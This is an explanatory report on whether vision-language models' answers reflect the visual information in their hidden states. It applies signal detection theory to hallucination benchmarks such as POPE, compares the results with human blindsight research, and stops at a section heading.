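# Do multimodal models report what they see? Measuring reports against internal perceptual evidence

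## What it means for a report to match what a model sees

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots that read receipts or describe photographs run on such models. When a VLM makes a mistake about an image, it may have failed to register the relevant detail, or it may have registered the detail and still answered incorrectly. To find out which, researchers compare the model's *report*, meaning its answer about the image, including any stated confidence, with the information inside the model when it answered.

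Suppose someone edits a photograph of a banana to make the fruit blue, shows it to a VLM and asks what colour the banana is. The model answers "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case, which has at least three explanations.

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to encode the colour, so that nothing inside it distinguishes this banana from an ordinary one. Or it may have encoded the colour but still given the answer that text alone makes likely, called the *language prior*. Written text mentions yellow bananas far more often than blue ones, so "yellow" is the likely answer even without the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call the first failure perceptual blindness and the second arbitration failure, and they argue that the ten models they tested show arbitration failure.

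The remaining possibility is a fixed answering habit, which depends on the form of the question rather than on anything about bananas. A model might say "yes" to most yes/no questions, or favour whichever option comes first. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found a similar problem with questions about size. When they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement with the original results fell to 48–54%. They suspect that the models were partly matching keywords, so they treat their size results with caution.

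These explanations can overlap, because a model that has lost the colour information still has to give an answer, and the language prior will supply "yellow" in that case too.

### From image to answer

Most current VLMs process images in roughly the same way. A *vision encoder*, a neural network that handles only the image, divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection step then converts these lists into *image tokens*, which have the format that the language model uses for words. The model places the image tokens before the tokens of the question, so its input is a single sequence, such as the image tokens for a picture of a banana followed by the tokens for "What colour is the banana?"

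The sequence then passes through the decoder, a stack of layers (28 to 80 in the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied). Each layer updates the list of numbers at every position and can use earlier positions but not later ones, a rule called causal masking. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that because the image tokens come before the question, whatever the decoder computes at their positions can depend only on the image.

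The model produces its answer at the last position in the sequence, so information about the banana's colour has to reach that position from earlier ones. There, the output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model either takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. *Readout* is the whole computation that turns information in the decoder into an answer.

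Errors can arise at each stage. The encoder may drop a detail that is too small or faint for its patches, such as a thin wisp of steam over a cup, and the projection step may lose something that the encoder kept. If the decoder therefore lacks the needed information, the error is a *perception failure*. The colour may also be present at the image positions but never reach the last position, or reach it and still score lower than "yellow". Both errors are *misreports*, a term that implies no intent and means that the answer contradicts information present in the decoder. An answering habit also acts late, raising the score of a favoured answer whatever the image contains. If the model samples its words at random, it will sometimes pick a wrong word even though the right one had the highest score.

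### Looking inside the model

Four terms are enough to follow most of the experiments.

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, that a model computes for one token after one layer. Every token has a hidden state after every layer, so one question about one image produces many thousands of them.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the banana's colour, from hidden states without changing the VLM. If the probe does well on images outside its training set, the hidden states carry information about colour, but the VLM may not use that information when it answers.

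The *logit lens* applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This gives the word that would score highest if the model stopped there. For the blue banana, a researcher can follow the scores of "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer and note where one overtakes the other.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model's hidden states affect its answer. Researchers run the model on an image of a normal yellow banana, save the hidden states, and insert them at a chosen layer while the model processes an image of a blue banana. If the answer switches from "blue" to "yellow", the replaced states were helping to produce the answer "blue".

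### What "see" and "evidence" mean

In this report, a model "sees" blue if its hidden states differ between blue and the alternatives in a way that some stated method can detect. *Internal evidence* is information in the hidden states that distinguishes the right answer from the others. Neither term is a claim about experience. An image file of a banana also contains the banana's colour, and nobody concludes from this that the file has visual experiences.

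Veikherman and colleagues define perceptual evidence precisely enough to compute it. In their example, a model reports that a red traffic light is green. For a question like this, the hidden states must locate the object and support the correct value more strongly than other values of the same kind (here, red over green or yellow). One probe tests for the object and another for the attribute, and evidence counts as present only if both probes detect their targets.

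Evidence in this sense depends on the method used to extract it. The raw pixels already contain the colour, and a large enough classifier could extract it from them without the VLM. Researchers therefore keep probes small, so that the VLM does most of the extraction. Veikherman and colleagues note that even a small probe may succeed by picking up a spurious cue, or may miss information that is present. They treat the presence of evidence as unobserved and use the probe's results to bound how often it is present.

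### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. To tell a perception failure from a misreport, we also need to know whether the evidence was present inside the model. This gives four cases, since an answer can be right or wrong with the evidence present or absent.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence in the hidden states** | The report matches the evidence | Misreport |
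| **No evidence in the hidden states** | Lucky guess, or a language prior that happens to be correct | Perception failure |

A model with no colour information can correctly answer "yellow" for an ordinary banana by relying on its prior. Altered images, such as a blue banana, mostly prevent this because the prior now gives the wrong answer. But accuracy on these images doesn't distinguish a model that failed to encode the colour from one that encoded it and reported something else. Imagine two models that each get 60 out of 100 altered images right. In its 40 errors, one model has no trace of the true colour in its hidden states, while the other has a clear trace every time. The first model needs a better encoder, which would do little for the second.

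Benchmark results nevertheless often come with a diagnosis of the errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which a Google team published in November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives a breakdown, in which misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%. Only 316 of the prompts (58%) include an image, so visual errors are more common than the mix of prompts would suggest.

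To make failures informative, Kelly and colleagues wrote each starting prompt to target a single skill and kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then built families of four closely related prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters had to answer each starting prompt correctly, and that the models worked without web search or code. These controls make it hard to blame a model's failure on an obscure question or a faulty tool.

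The 73% figure covers models from competing companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and no one lab can read the hidden states of all of them. The figure therefore has to be based on the prompts, the answers and whatever reasoning the models wrote out. That reasoning is also a report, so if a model writes "I can see five mugs" before it answers "five", the sentence is no better a guide to its hidden states than the answer.

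One of the public prompts asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. A model that says "five" may have missed the steam over one mug. It may also have detected all the steam but miscounted, or included a mug from the background. All three look like visual errors judging from the answer alone, but the steam is missing from the hidden states only in the first case.

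Other behavioural evidence narrows down the possible causes of an error without deciding between these two explanations. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This would happen if the information were missing, since reasoning cannot restore a lost detail, but also if the information were present and the readout kept failing to pick it up. A researcher could describe the mugs in words and ask the same question again. A correct answer would show that the model can count them and understands the question. The fault would then lie somewhere between the image and the answer, but that still includes most of the model.

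The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family when they had four tries, but on average they got only 85.8% of families right on every prompt and every try. Part of this inconsistency comes from models that answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the closed models work like the open ones described above, the hidden states at the image positions should be the same on both tries, apart from rounding noise, because chance enters only when the model samples its words. The model would then have the same image information both times. The wrong answers could be misreports, but a model whose image information didn't clearly distinguish four mugs from five would also be right on some tries and wrong on others.

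Benchmark counts of perception errors can include misreports, in which a model represents the image correctly but describes it wrongly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorts 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause and attributes 53% to visual perception. It defines perception errors as errors about properties explicitly present in the visual signal. Under that definition, calling a blue object "yellow" is a perception error whether or not the model's hidden states contained blue. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short-answer questions, filters out ambiguous items and shortcuts through text or background knowledge, so that errors reflect perceptual limits more than misunderstandings of the task. This filtering rules out some other explanations for a wrong answer, but it doesn't rule out misreports.

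So the 73% is best read as a useful measure of where models go wrong in the task, but it is compatible with almost any split between perception failures and misreports.

### The limit set by closed models

Researchers can read a model's hidden states only if they run the model on their own machines or have the developer's cooperation. Developers of open-weight models publish the *parameters*, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Most internal evidence therefore comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 72 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues study models with 7 to 72 billion, and Veikherman and colleagues use two models with about 7 billion each.

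The strongest models are closed. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam, getting 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and every prompt right in 92.4% of families. An outsider can send Astra a picture and read the reply, but can't probe or patch its hidden states.

It is unclear how far findings from the open models carry over to Astra. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present in most of their two models' errors, which would make misreports the main problem there. But the balance changes with model size. In the Qwen2-VL family, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the colour in the image outscored the prior on 75% of altered images at 7 billion parameters and 96% at 72 billion. A small open model's misreport rate is therefore a poor estimate of Astra's, and the errors a much stronger model still makes may well be of a different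 kind.

Outsiders studying closed models work with images, questions and answers. Psychophysics, the study of how people's reports relate to measured stimuli, developed using much the same material. Its basic method separates how well an observer tells two stimuli apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes (the criterion).

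## Separating sensitivity from response bias

Suppose Ana and Ben look at the same 200 photographs, 100 with a chair and 100 without, and answer "Is there a chair?" Ana finds 84 of the chairs and wrongly reports a chair in 16 of the photographs without one. Ben finds 98 of the chairs but wrongly reports one in 50 photographs. Ana is right 84% of the time and Ben 74%. Under *signal detection theory*, the standard analysis of such data, they are about equally good at telling photographs with a chair from those without, and Ben's accuracy is lower because he is more willing to say yes.

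Psychologists call a correct "yes" a *hit* and an incorrect one a *false alarm*. A "no" to a photograph of a chair is a *miss*. The hit rate H is the share of chair photographs that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of chairless photographs that do. Neither rate is very informative alone. As Schmidt points out in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* (2015), a given hit rate indicates poor detection if the false-alarm rate is about as high, and good detection if the false-alarm rate is low.

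### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each photograph gives the observer evidence for a chair, measured by a single number x. This number varies because some chairs are small or half hidden, some rooms without chairs contain chair-like things, and the observer's processing is noisy. Across photographs without a chair, x follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and across photographs with one, it follows a bell curve centred on +d′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the observer can only guess.

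The observer says yes whenever x exceeds a threshold c, the *criterion*. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two curves. A negative c means the observer says yes on weak evidence (a yes-bias), and a positive c means the observer needs strong evidence to say yes.

The hit rate is the part of the chair curve that lies above c. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The centre of the chair curve lies d′/2 − c above the threshold, and the centre of the chairless curve lies −d′/2 − c above it, so

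H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two equations to model how people recognise items they have studied before. To go from observed rates back to the observer, let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d′:

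d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. For Ben, z(0.98) is about 2 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is again 2 but c is −1.

Schmidt contrasts signal detection theory with older threshold theories, in which a stimulus either puts the observer into a "detect" state or doesn't. In a threshold theory, a miss can mean that the stimulus didn't register at all, but in signal detection theory it only means that the evidence fell short of the criterion. A more lenient observer might have said yes on the same evidence. So a VLM's "no" doesn't by itself show that it failed to perceive something.

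A low d′ isn't conclusive either, because x stands for the evidence at the moment of decision and excludes anything the model lost between the image positions and the last position. Sensitivity computed from answers is therefore a lower bound on what the hidden states contain. An extreme criterion is easier to interpret because it concerns only how evidence becomes an answer.

### ROC curves and unequal variance

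Ben could answer more like Ana by demanding more evidence. As c rises with d′ fixed, H and F both fall from 1 to 0, and plotting H against F gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Ana and Ben are at different points on the same curve. A more sensitive observer's curve bows further towards the top left corner, where hits are common and false alarms are rare. If an observer is only guessing, the curve is the diagonal, where H equals F.

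All of this assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Suppose instead that the evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without a chair, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 with one. With the threshold at 0.5, H is 84% and F is 31%, so the formula gives d′ = 1.5. With the threshold at 2, H is 50% and F is 2.3%, so it gives d′ = 2.0. Moving the threshold alone has raised the observer's apparent sensitivity by a third.

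Graded answers can reveal unequal variance, which a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't. *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* points out that ratings yield an ROC curve, since each rating level acts as a separate criterion. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 if the two evidence distributions are equally wide, and the slope drops below 1 if the evidence varies more when a chair is present. *Visual processing* fits such curves to people's confidence ratings and reports d_a, a measure that allows for unequal widths and equals d′ when they match. With an open-weight VLM, a researcher can use the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" as a very fine-grained rating, and researchers have begun to test the theory's assumptions this way. If a paper reports only the counts of yes and no answers, readers can't check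 whether the variances are equal.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a correction because z is infinite there. The log-linear correction replaces k yes answers out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 18 VLMs. The hearing experiments in *Testing multi-scale processing in the auditory system* instead add half an artificial error to any perfect block, which caps d′ at 4.482. The corrected d′ for a perfect score depends heavily on the number of trials. Under the log-linear rule, it is about 4.5 with 39 trials of each kind and about 6.8 with 1,500.

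### Sensitivity and criterion in POPE

A VLM *hallucinates* an object when it reports one that isn't in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used test for this, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is yes half the time. The benchmark has three splits of 3,000 questions each, which differ in their choice of absent objects. The random split uses any absent object, and the popular split uses objects that are common in the dataset as a whole. The adversarial split uses objects that usually appear alongside something in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

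The usual scores are accuracy, precision (the share of yes answers that are right), recall (the hit rate) and F1, which combines precision and recall. None of them separates d′ from c, and a model that answers yes to everything still gets an F1 of 0.667. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in assessments of building damage. If many buildings in a benchmark are in the "red" category, a model that starts saying "red" more readily can improve its recall, accuracy and F1 without getting any better at telling the buildings apart.

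CAST, a method from Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), shows why this matters. They noticed that VLMs draw more heavily on the image when asked to describe it in detail than when asked a specific question. They measured the average difference this makes to the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. They then added that difference to the outputs of 100 heads while the model answered ordinary questions. They describe the result as stronger visual perception and less hallucination.

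Li and colleagues print the full counts on the popular split for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Before the change, the model had 1,360 hits and 274 false alarms, each out of 1,500. Afterwards it had 1,277 hits and 120 false alarms. They don't report d′ or c, but we calculate from these counts that d′ rises from about 2.23 to 2.45 and c goes from −0.21 to +0.18. The model became somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones, and its bias shifted from yes to no. The stricter criterion also led to 83 more misses.

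Roughly three quarters of the drop in hallucinations, or a little more, comes from a reduced willingness to say yes. If CAST had moved c by the same amount and left d′ alone, false alarms would have fallen from 274 to about 147, which accounts for 127 of the 154 that disappeared. If we change d′ first and c afterwards, the criterion accounts for 112. Accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%, and this gain reflects the higher d′, since the criterion shift alone would have left accuracy almost unchanged. The counts on the random split show a similar pattern, with d′ going from 2.36 to 2.68 and c from −0.06 to +0.26.

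The gain of 0.22 in d′ is uncertain. A variance formula in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* implies a standard error of about 0.09, if we treat all the answers as independent. The calculation also assumes equal variance. If the evidence for present objects varied about 1.8 times as much as the evidence for absent ones, both pairs of rates would lie on a single ROC curve, and CAST would have changed only the criterion. We have no particular reason to expect such a large imbalance, but only the full curves before and after CAST would rule it out. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In their main results, where the model samples its answers, Li and colleagues give unmodified LLaVA an accuracy of 81.9% on this split, compared with the 86.2% that follows from the counts. Their headline improvement of 6.4 points is therefore much larger than the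 2.4 points analysed here.

Other methods appear to have changed little except the criterion. *Contrastive decoding* tries to cancel the language prior by running a VLM twice, once normally and once with a damaged input such as a noisy image, and pushing the answer away from what the damaged run makes more likely. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that the damaged runs mostly lean towards "no", so the method pushes answers towards "yes" whatever the image shows. This helps where the model answers yes too rarely. On the random split built from the COCO image collection, a noisy-image version raised LLaVA's yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from the GQA image collection, where the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time, the same method raised the yes-rate to 63.3% and cut accuracy from 80.9% to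 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer yes where possible produced comparable gains on COCO.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran a more direct test. They replaced the contrastive term with a single constant, added to the gap between the yes and no logits on all 9,000 COCO questions. The constant contains no information about the images, so it can only move the criterion. The best constant raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, while the best of three contrastive methods reached 85.89%. The constant has a slight advantage because they chose it on the same questions they used to measure accuracy, but a method meant to correct individual hallucinations should still beat it.

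Some apparent hallucinations on POPE are errors in the answer key. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels and removes ambiguous questions. On one split, about half of the objects that models had supposedly hallucinated were mislabelled, and some of the top models by F1, including InternVL2.5-8B, fell to the bottom of the ranking after these changes. If a chair is in the image but labelled absent, a correct report of it counts as a false alarm, so label errors can distort both d′ and c.

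### How researchers extract the yes or no

POPE scores also depend on how a researcher's software turns the model's output into an answer. The vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5 has four entries each for "yes" and "no", because each word can be capitalised or not and can come with or without a preceding space. A program that compares the logits of only one entry for each word may pick forms that the model never uses at that point in a sentence.

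Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that the choice of tokens used to read out an answer can change the results a great deal. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 questions and recorded the word it produced each time. It always answered "Yes" or "No", capitalised and preceded by a space. A two-token readout that compares lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space misses both of these tokens. On the adversarial split, this readout turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes" and lowered F1 from 0.822 to 0.761. An eight-token readout that includes every form reproduced the model's answers.

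That difference of 6.1 points is larger than the improvement on the adversarial split in five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. The audit doesn't show that any particular published gain is false, because none of the six papers states its readout, Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't confirm that any of them used the faulty one, and they ran their own model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits. The problem does extend beyond LLaVA-1.5, whose eight token numbers give an F1 of 0.00 on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL, two models with different vocabularies. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" avoids token numbers, but for InstructBLIP, Jayakumar and Thilak's software searched the wrong part of the text and scored every answer as yes.

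We can use the counts for the popular split to put the readout on the same scale as CAST. We calculated all the values of d′ and c below, and reconstructed the rates for Yin and colleagues from their accuracy and yes-rate.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's popular split | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, unmodified | 90.7% | 18.3% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues, with CAST | 85.1% | 8.0% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
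| Yin and colleagues, unmodified | 76.2% | 4.6% | 2.40 | +0.49 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, eight-token readout | 79.4% | 7.5% | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, two-token readout | 96.1% | 45.3% | 1.88 | −0.82 |

Three groups measured the unmodified model with a valid readout or one they did not specify, and got d′ values between 2.23 and 2.40. CAST's 2.45 is only slightly above this range. The criterion, c, varies far more. LLaVA has a yes-bias in one group's measurements and a no-bias in the other two groups', presumably because the prompts, decoding or precision differed. The faulty readout also shifts c by more than one standard deviation, even though the model's answers are exactly the same.

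So it makes little sense to speak of a VLM as having a single criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that judge whether a text is AI-written. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts came from AI instead of 20%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it didn't move, because the models gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts.

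### What a forced choice changes

Another way to deal with the criterion is to use a two-alternative *forced choice*, in which the observer sees two photographs, exactly one of which shows a chair, and says which one it is. A general tendency to report chairs doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

The formula follows from the same two bell curves. The chair photograph produces evidence with mean d′/2, and the other produces evidence with mean −d′/2. An unbiased observer picks the photograph with more evidence and is right whenever the difference between the two is positive. That difference has mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add up, and so its standard deviation is √2. Therefore

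proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Expected accuracy in a forced choice is also the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random chair photograph yields more evidence than a random chairless one. With d′ = 1, an observer would get 76% in a forced choice but at most 69% on yes/no questions. The forced choice is easier even for an unbiased observer, because each decision uses two pieces of evidence. If LLaVA's d′ on the popular split is 2.23, we should expect about 94% in a forced choice and at most 87% on yes/no questions, so a gap of this size is not evidence of a yes-bias.

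The formula assumes equal variance, independent evidence from the two photographs, and an observer with no preference for one position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that forced-choice tasks are open to position bias, while yes/no tasks are open to criterion bias. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that an observer who favours the first option will score too high when that option is correct and too low when it is not. Researchers can check for this by presenting every pair in both orders.

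### The lamp experiment

A small experiment tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same images with yes/no and forced-choice questions. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", the model said yes for all 39 photographs with a lamp and all 39 without one. The experimenter then asked which of two things was in the image, such as a lamp or a dog, and ran each question in both orders. The model named the right object in 75 of 78 trials, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog". In the remaining trial, it called a phone a car. People can also sometimes identify in a forced choice what they have just denied seeing, though LLaVA made the opposite error on the yes/no questions by reporting lamps that weren't there.

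The yes/no answers can't be used to measure d′, because they were "yes" for 39 out of 39 photographs in both conditions. The log-linear correction gives d′ = 0 only because the two corrected rates are identical, so it doesn't show that the true value is zero. An observer with d′ = 2.3 and a very lenient criterion of −3.5 would have a false-alarm rate of 99%, and would say yes to all 39 lampless photographs about 69% of the time. An observer who ignored the photographs and always said yes would produce the same data. To tell them apart, a researcher could use prompts that discourage "yes" until some answers change, or use the gap between the yes and no logits as a rating. The experimenter tracked this gap through the layers and found almost the same curve for present and absent objects. This suggests that little of the evidence reached the yes/no decision, although average curves can hide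 small differences that hold image by image.

The model's hidden states did differ between present and absent objects. The experimenter used the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, now or later in the output. At the image positions, the word for an object in the picture had a median rank of 16 among the 32,000 vocabulary entries. The word for the absent lamp ranked 111 when the question mentioned it, and words for absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430. An ordinary logit lens separated present from absent objects in much the same way.

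The gap between 430 and 111 may come from the order of the prompt. The experiment put the question before the image, so the word "lamp" could influence the hidden states at the image positions. Causal masking would prevent this in the more usual order, with the image first. The prompt order might also help explain the extreme yes-rate. In the valid POPE measurements above, unmodified LLaVA's false-alarm rate was between 5% and 18%, far below 100%. Nobody has tested whether the prompt order, the wording or the choice of images accounts for the difference.

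The forced-choice test differs from a textbook two-interval task, so the d′ of about 2.5 to 3.2 that the formula would give may be misleading. In the textbook task, the observer looks for the same thing in two places. Here the model compared two words against one image, and it could choose "dog" because the evidence for a dog was overwhelming, with no information about whether there was a lamp. A closer match would be to show two photographs, one with a lamp, and ask which one has it.

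The result still rules out the explanation that the model failed to register these images or couldn't turn visual information into a correct answer. But it comes from 39 images in 13 categories and a single model from 2023, so it doesn't establish how often a model wrongly answers "yes" despite having good evidence, and we can infer even less from it about current models.

### Why models say yes

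The most common explanation for the yes-bias is training data. Li and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute it to fine-tuning on examples in which the right answer is usually yes. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) proposes the same hypothesis for errors on visual illusions. VLMs kept confirming that an illusion was present after the image had been edited to break it, possibly because training images that look like a famous illusion nearly always come with text identifying them as one. The paper considers it unlikely that the models inherited human weaknesses from human writing, because people can be fooled in both directions while the models' errors all went towards yes. The training-data explanation is plausible, but the direct test would be to train the same model on balanced data and see whether the bias disappears.

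Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, call explanations that cite training data tentative and look for a cause inside the model. A VLM's input usually begins with a start marker and standing instructions, and earlier studies found that these often receive over 70% of the decoder's attention despite containing little information. Chan and colleagues removed this attention in the last eight of LLaVA's 32 layers and divided it between the image and the question. The yes-rate fell, and on five of six benchmarks the method worked better than only increasing attention to the image. Removing the attention without reassigning it had little effect. Giving all of it to the question worked better than giving all of it to the image. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that models say yes because they attend too little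 to the image.

These interventions show that late attention affects the bias, but not whether sensitivity improved. On three of the benchmarks, the unmodified model answered yes more than 90% of the time. On one of these, Winoground, the share of question pairs with both answers right more than doubled after the intervention. A change in criterion alone could produce this increase. By our calculation, an observer with d′ = 1 and c = −1.5 answers yes 91% of the time and gets both answers right in about 15% of pairs, if the answers are independent. Moving c to zero raises this to 48%. The attention account is also compatible with the training-data account, since training on unbalanced data could produce this pattern of attention.

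Some false yeses depend more on the images than on a habit of saying yes. Rayeed and colleagues showed 18 VLMs pairs of animal photographs and asked whether both were of the same individual. The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18 models, and more negative on harder pairs. In the hardest condition, where different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different, 17 models had a d′ below zero. A habit of saying yes can't produce a negative d′, because it raises hits and false alarms together. The models must have been responding to resemblance, which pointed to the wrong answer in this condition.

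Resemblance and context can also lower c, making the model look more lenient, when its threshold hasn't moved. This happens because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint rises when absent objects produce more evidence. In Jayakumar and Thilak's results with the eight-token readout, LLaVA had 43 false alarms on the random split, 112 on the popular split and 182 on the adversarial split, while its hits hardly changed (1,191, 1,191 and 1,174). By our calculation, d′ falls from 2.72 to 2.26 to 1.95, and c falls from +0.54 to +0.31 to +0.19. The steady hit rate suggests that the threshold stayed about the same and that absent objects produced more evidence when they fitted the scene.

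## People who deny seeing what they can identify

Psychologists who study human vision often meet people who say they saw nothing, then correctly name or locate the stimulus. Such a person may have lost sensitivity, so only weak evidence reaches the decision. They may have good evidence but a cautious criterion for saying they saw something. Or their brain may use information about the stimulus to guide a choice without producing any awareness of it, which would be a real split between discrimination and awareness. Psychologists still disagree about whether that last case ever occurs.

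### Blindsight

Most of the information the eyes send to the cortex arrives first at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. People who lose V1 on one side become blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Some can still point to a light in the blind half, or choose correctly between two shapes shown there, while insisting that they see nothing and are only guessing. This ability is called *blindsight*.

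*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments with a patient, DB. When DB guessed where a light had flashed, he was only roughly right if he moved his eyes to the spot, but much more accurate if he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance, and did better with larger shapes.

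The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. According to Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, GY says he has no vision to his right and that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet in some tests he is right almost 100% of the time about which way something moved through his blind field.

Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, distinguish type 1 blindsight, in which the patient reports no awareness, from type 2, in which the patient has some feeling that something happened. They also describe a disputed condition called blindsense, in which patients correctly sense that a stimulus is present but perform at chance when forced to choose. If blindsense is real, patients can be aware of a stimulus without being able to discriminate it, as well as the reverse.

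The usual evidence for blindsight has a weakness that critics pointed out in the early 1980s. Doctors map the blind area with a yes/no test, asking patients to respond whenever they see a light, while experimenters measure the remaining ability with forced choices. A cautious criterion lowers the yes/no score but doesn't affect the forced-choice score. By our calculation, an observer with d′ = 1.5 and c = 2 says yes to only 11% of stimuli but picks the right one of two intervals 86% of the time. These results look like blindsight, although the observer uses the same evidence in both tasks.

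### GY's sensitivity in two tasks

Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested this explanation by measuring GY's sensitivity separately from his criterion. They used the same stimulus in a yes/no task and a forced-choice task. After correction for the √2 advantage of forced choice, people with normal vision were about equally sensitive in the two tasks, but GY was significantly more sensitive in the forced-choice task. A cautious criterion can't produce that difference if it stays constant.

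In a follow-up the next year, the same researchers found that GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in the forced choice. A gap this large could make him look blindsighted if only the percentages of correct answers were compared. With moving stimuli, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so the difference in criterion was enough to explain the results. His sensitivity was higher in the forced choice only with static stimuli.

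That advantage could still come from the criterion if it was unstable. Suppose GY's threshold varies randomly from trial to trial with standard deviation s. This adds to the variability of the evidence, so his yes/no sensitivity appears to be d′/√(1 + s²). With s = 1, a true d′ of 2 would appear to be 1.4. The forced choice avoids this problem because the observer only compares two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001, and Phillips notes that they found dependencies between GY's successive answers that fit it.

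Monkeys show the same pattern. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques whose V1 had been removed on one side. The monkeys were trained to look at a target for a reward. In the forced-choice task, the target appeared at one of two locations in the affected field, and the monkeys chose the correct one on 94% and 92% of trials. In the yes/no task, they had to keep their eyes still if no target appeared, and they looked at the target on only 51% and 58% of the trials that had one. Their sensitivity was lower in the yes/no task even after Yoshida and Isa allowed for bias and unequal variance. Sensitivity didn't differ in this way between the tasks when faint targets appeared in the intact field, so weak evidence alone doesn't explain the difference.

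A cautious criterion doesn't explain the result either, because both monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the affected field, though in one the bias fell just short of significance. An unstable criterion could still explain it. It is also unclear what the result implies about awareness, because a monkey that keeps its eyes still is trying to earn juice and may not be reporting that it saw nothing.

### The dispute over what GY experiences

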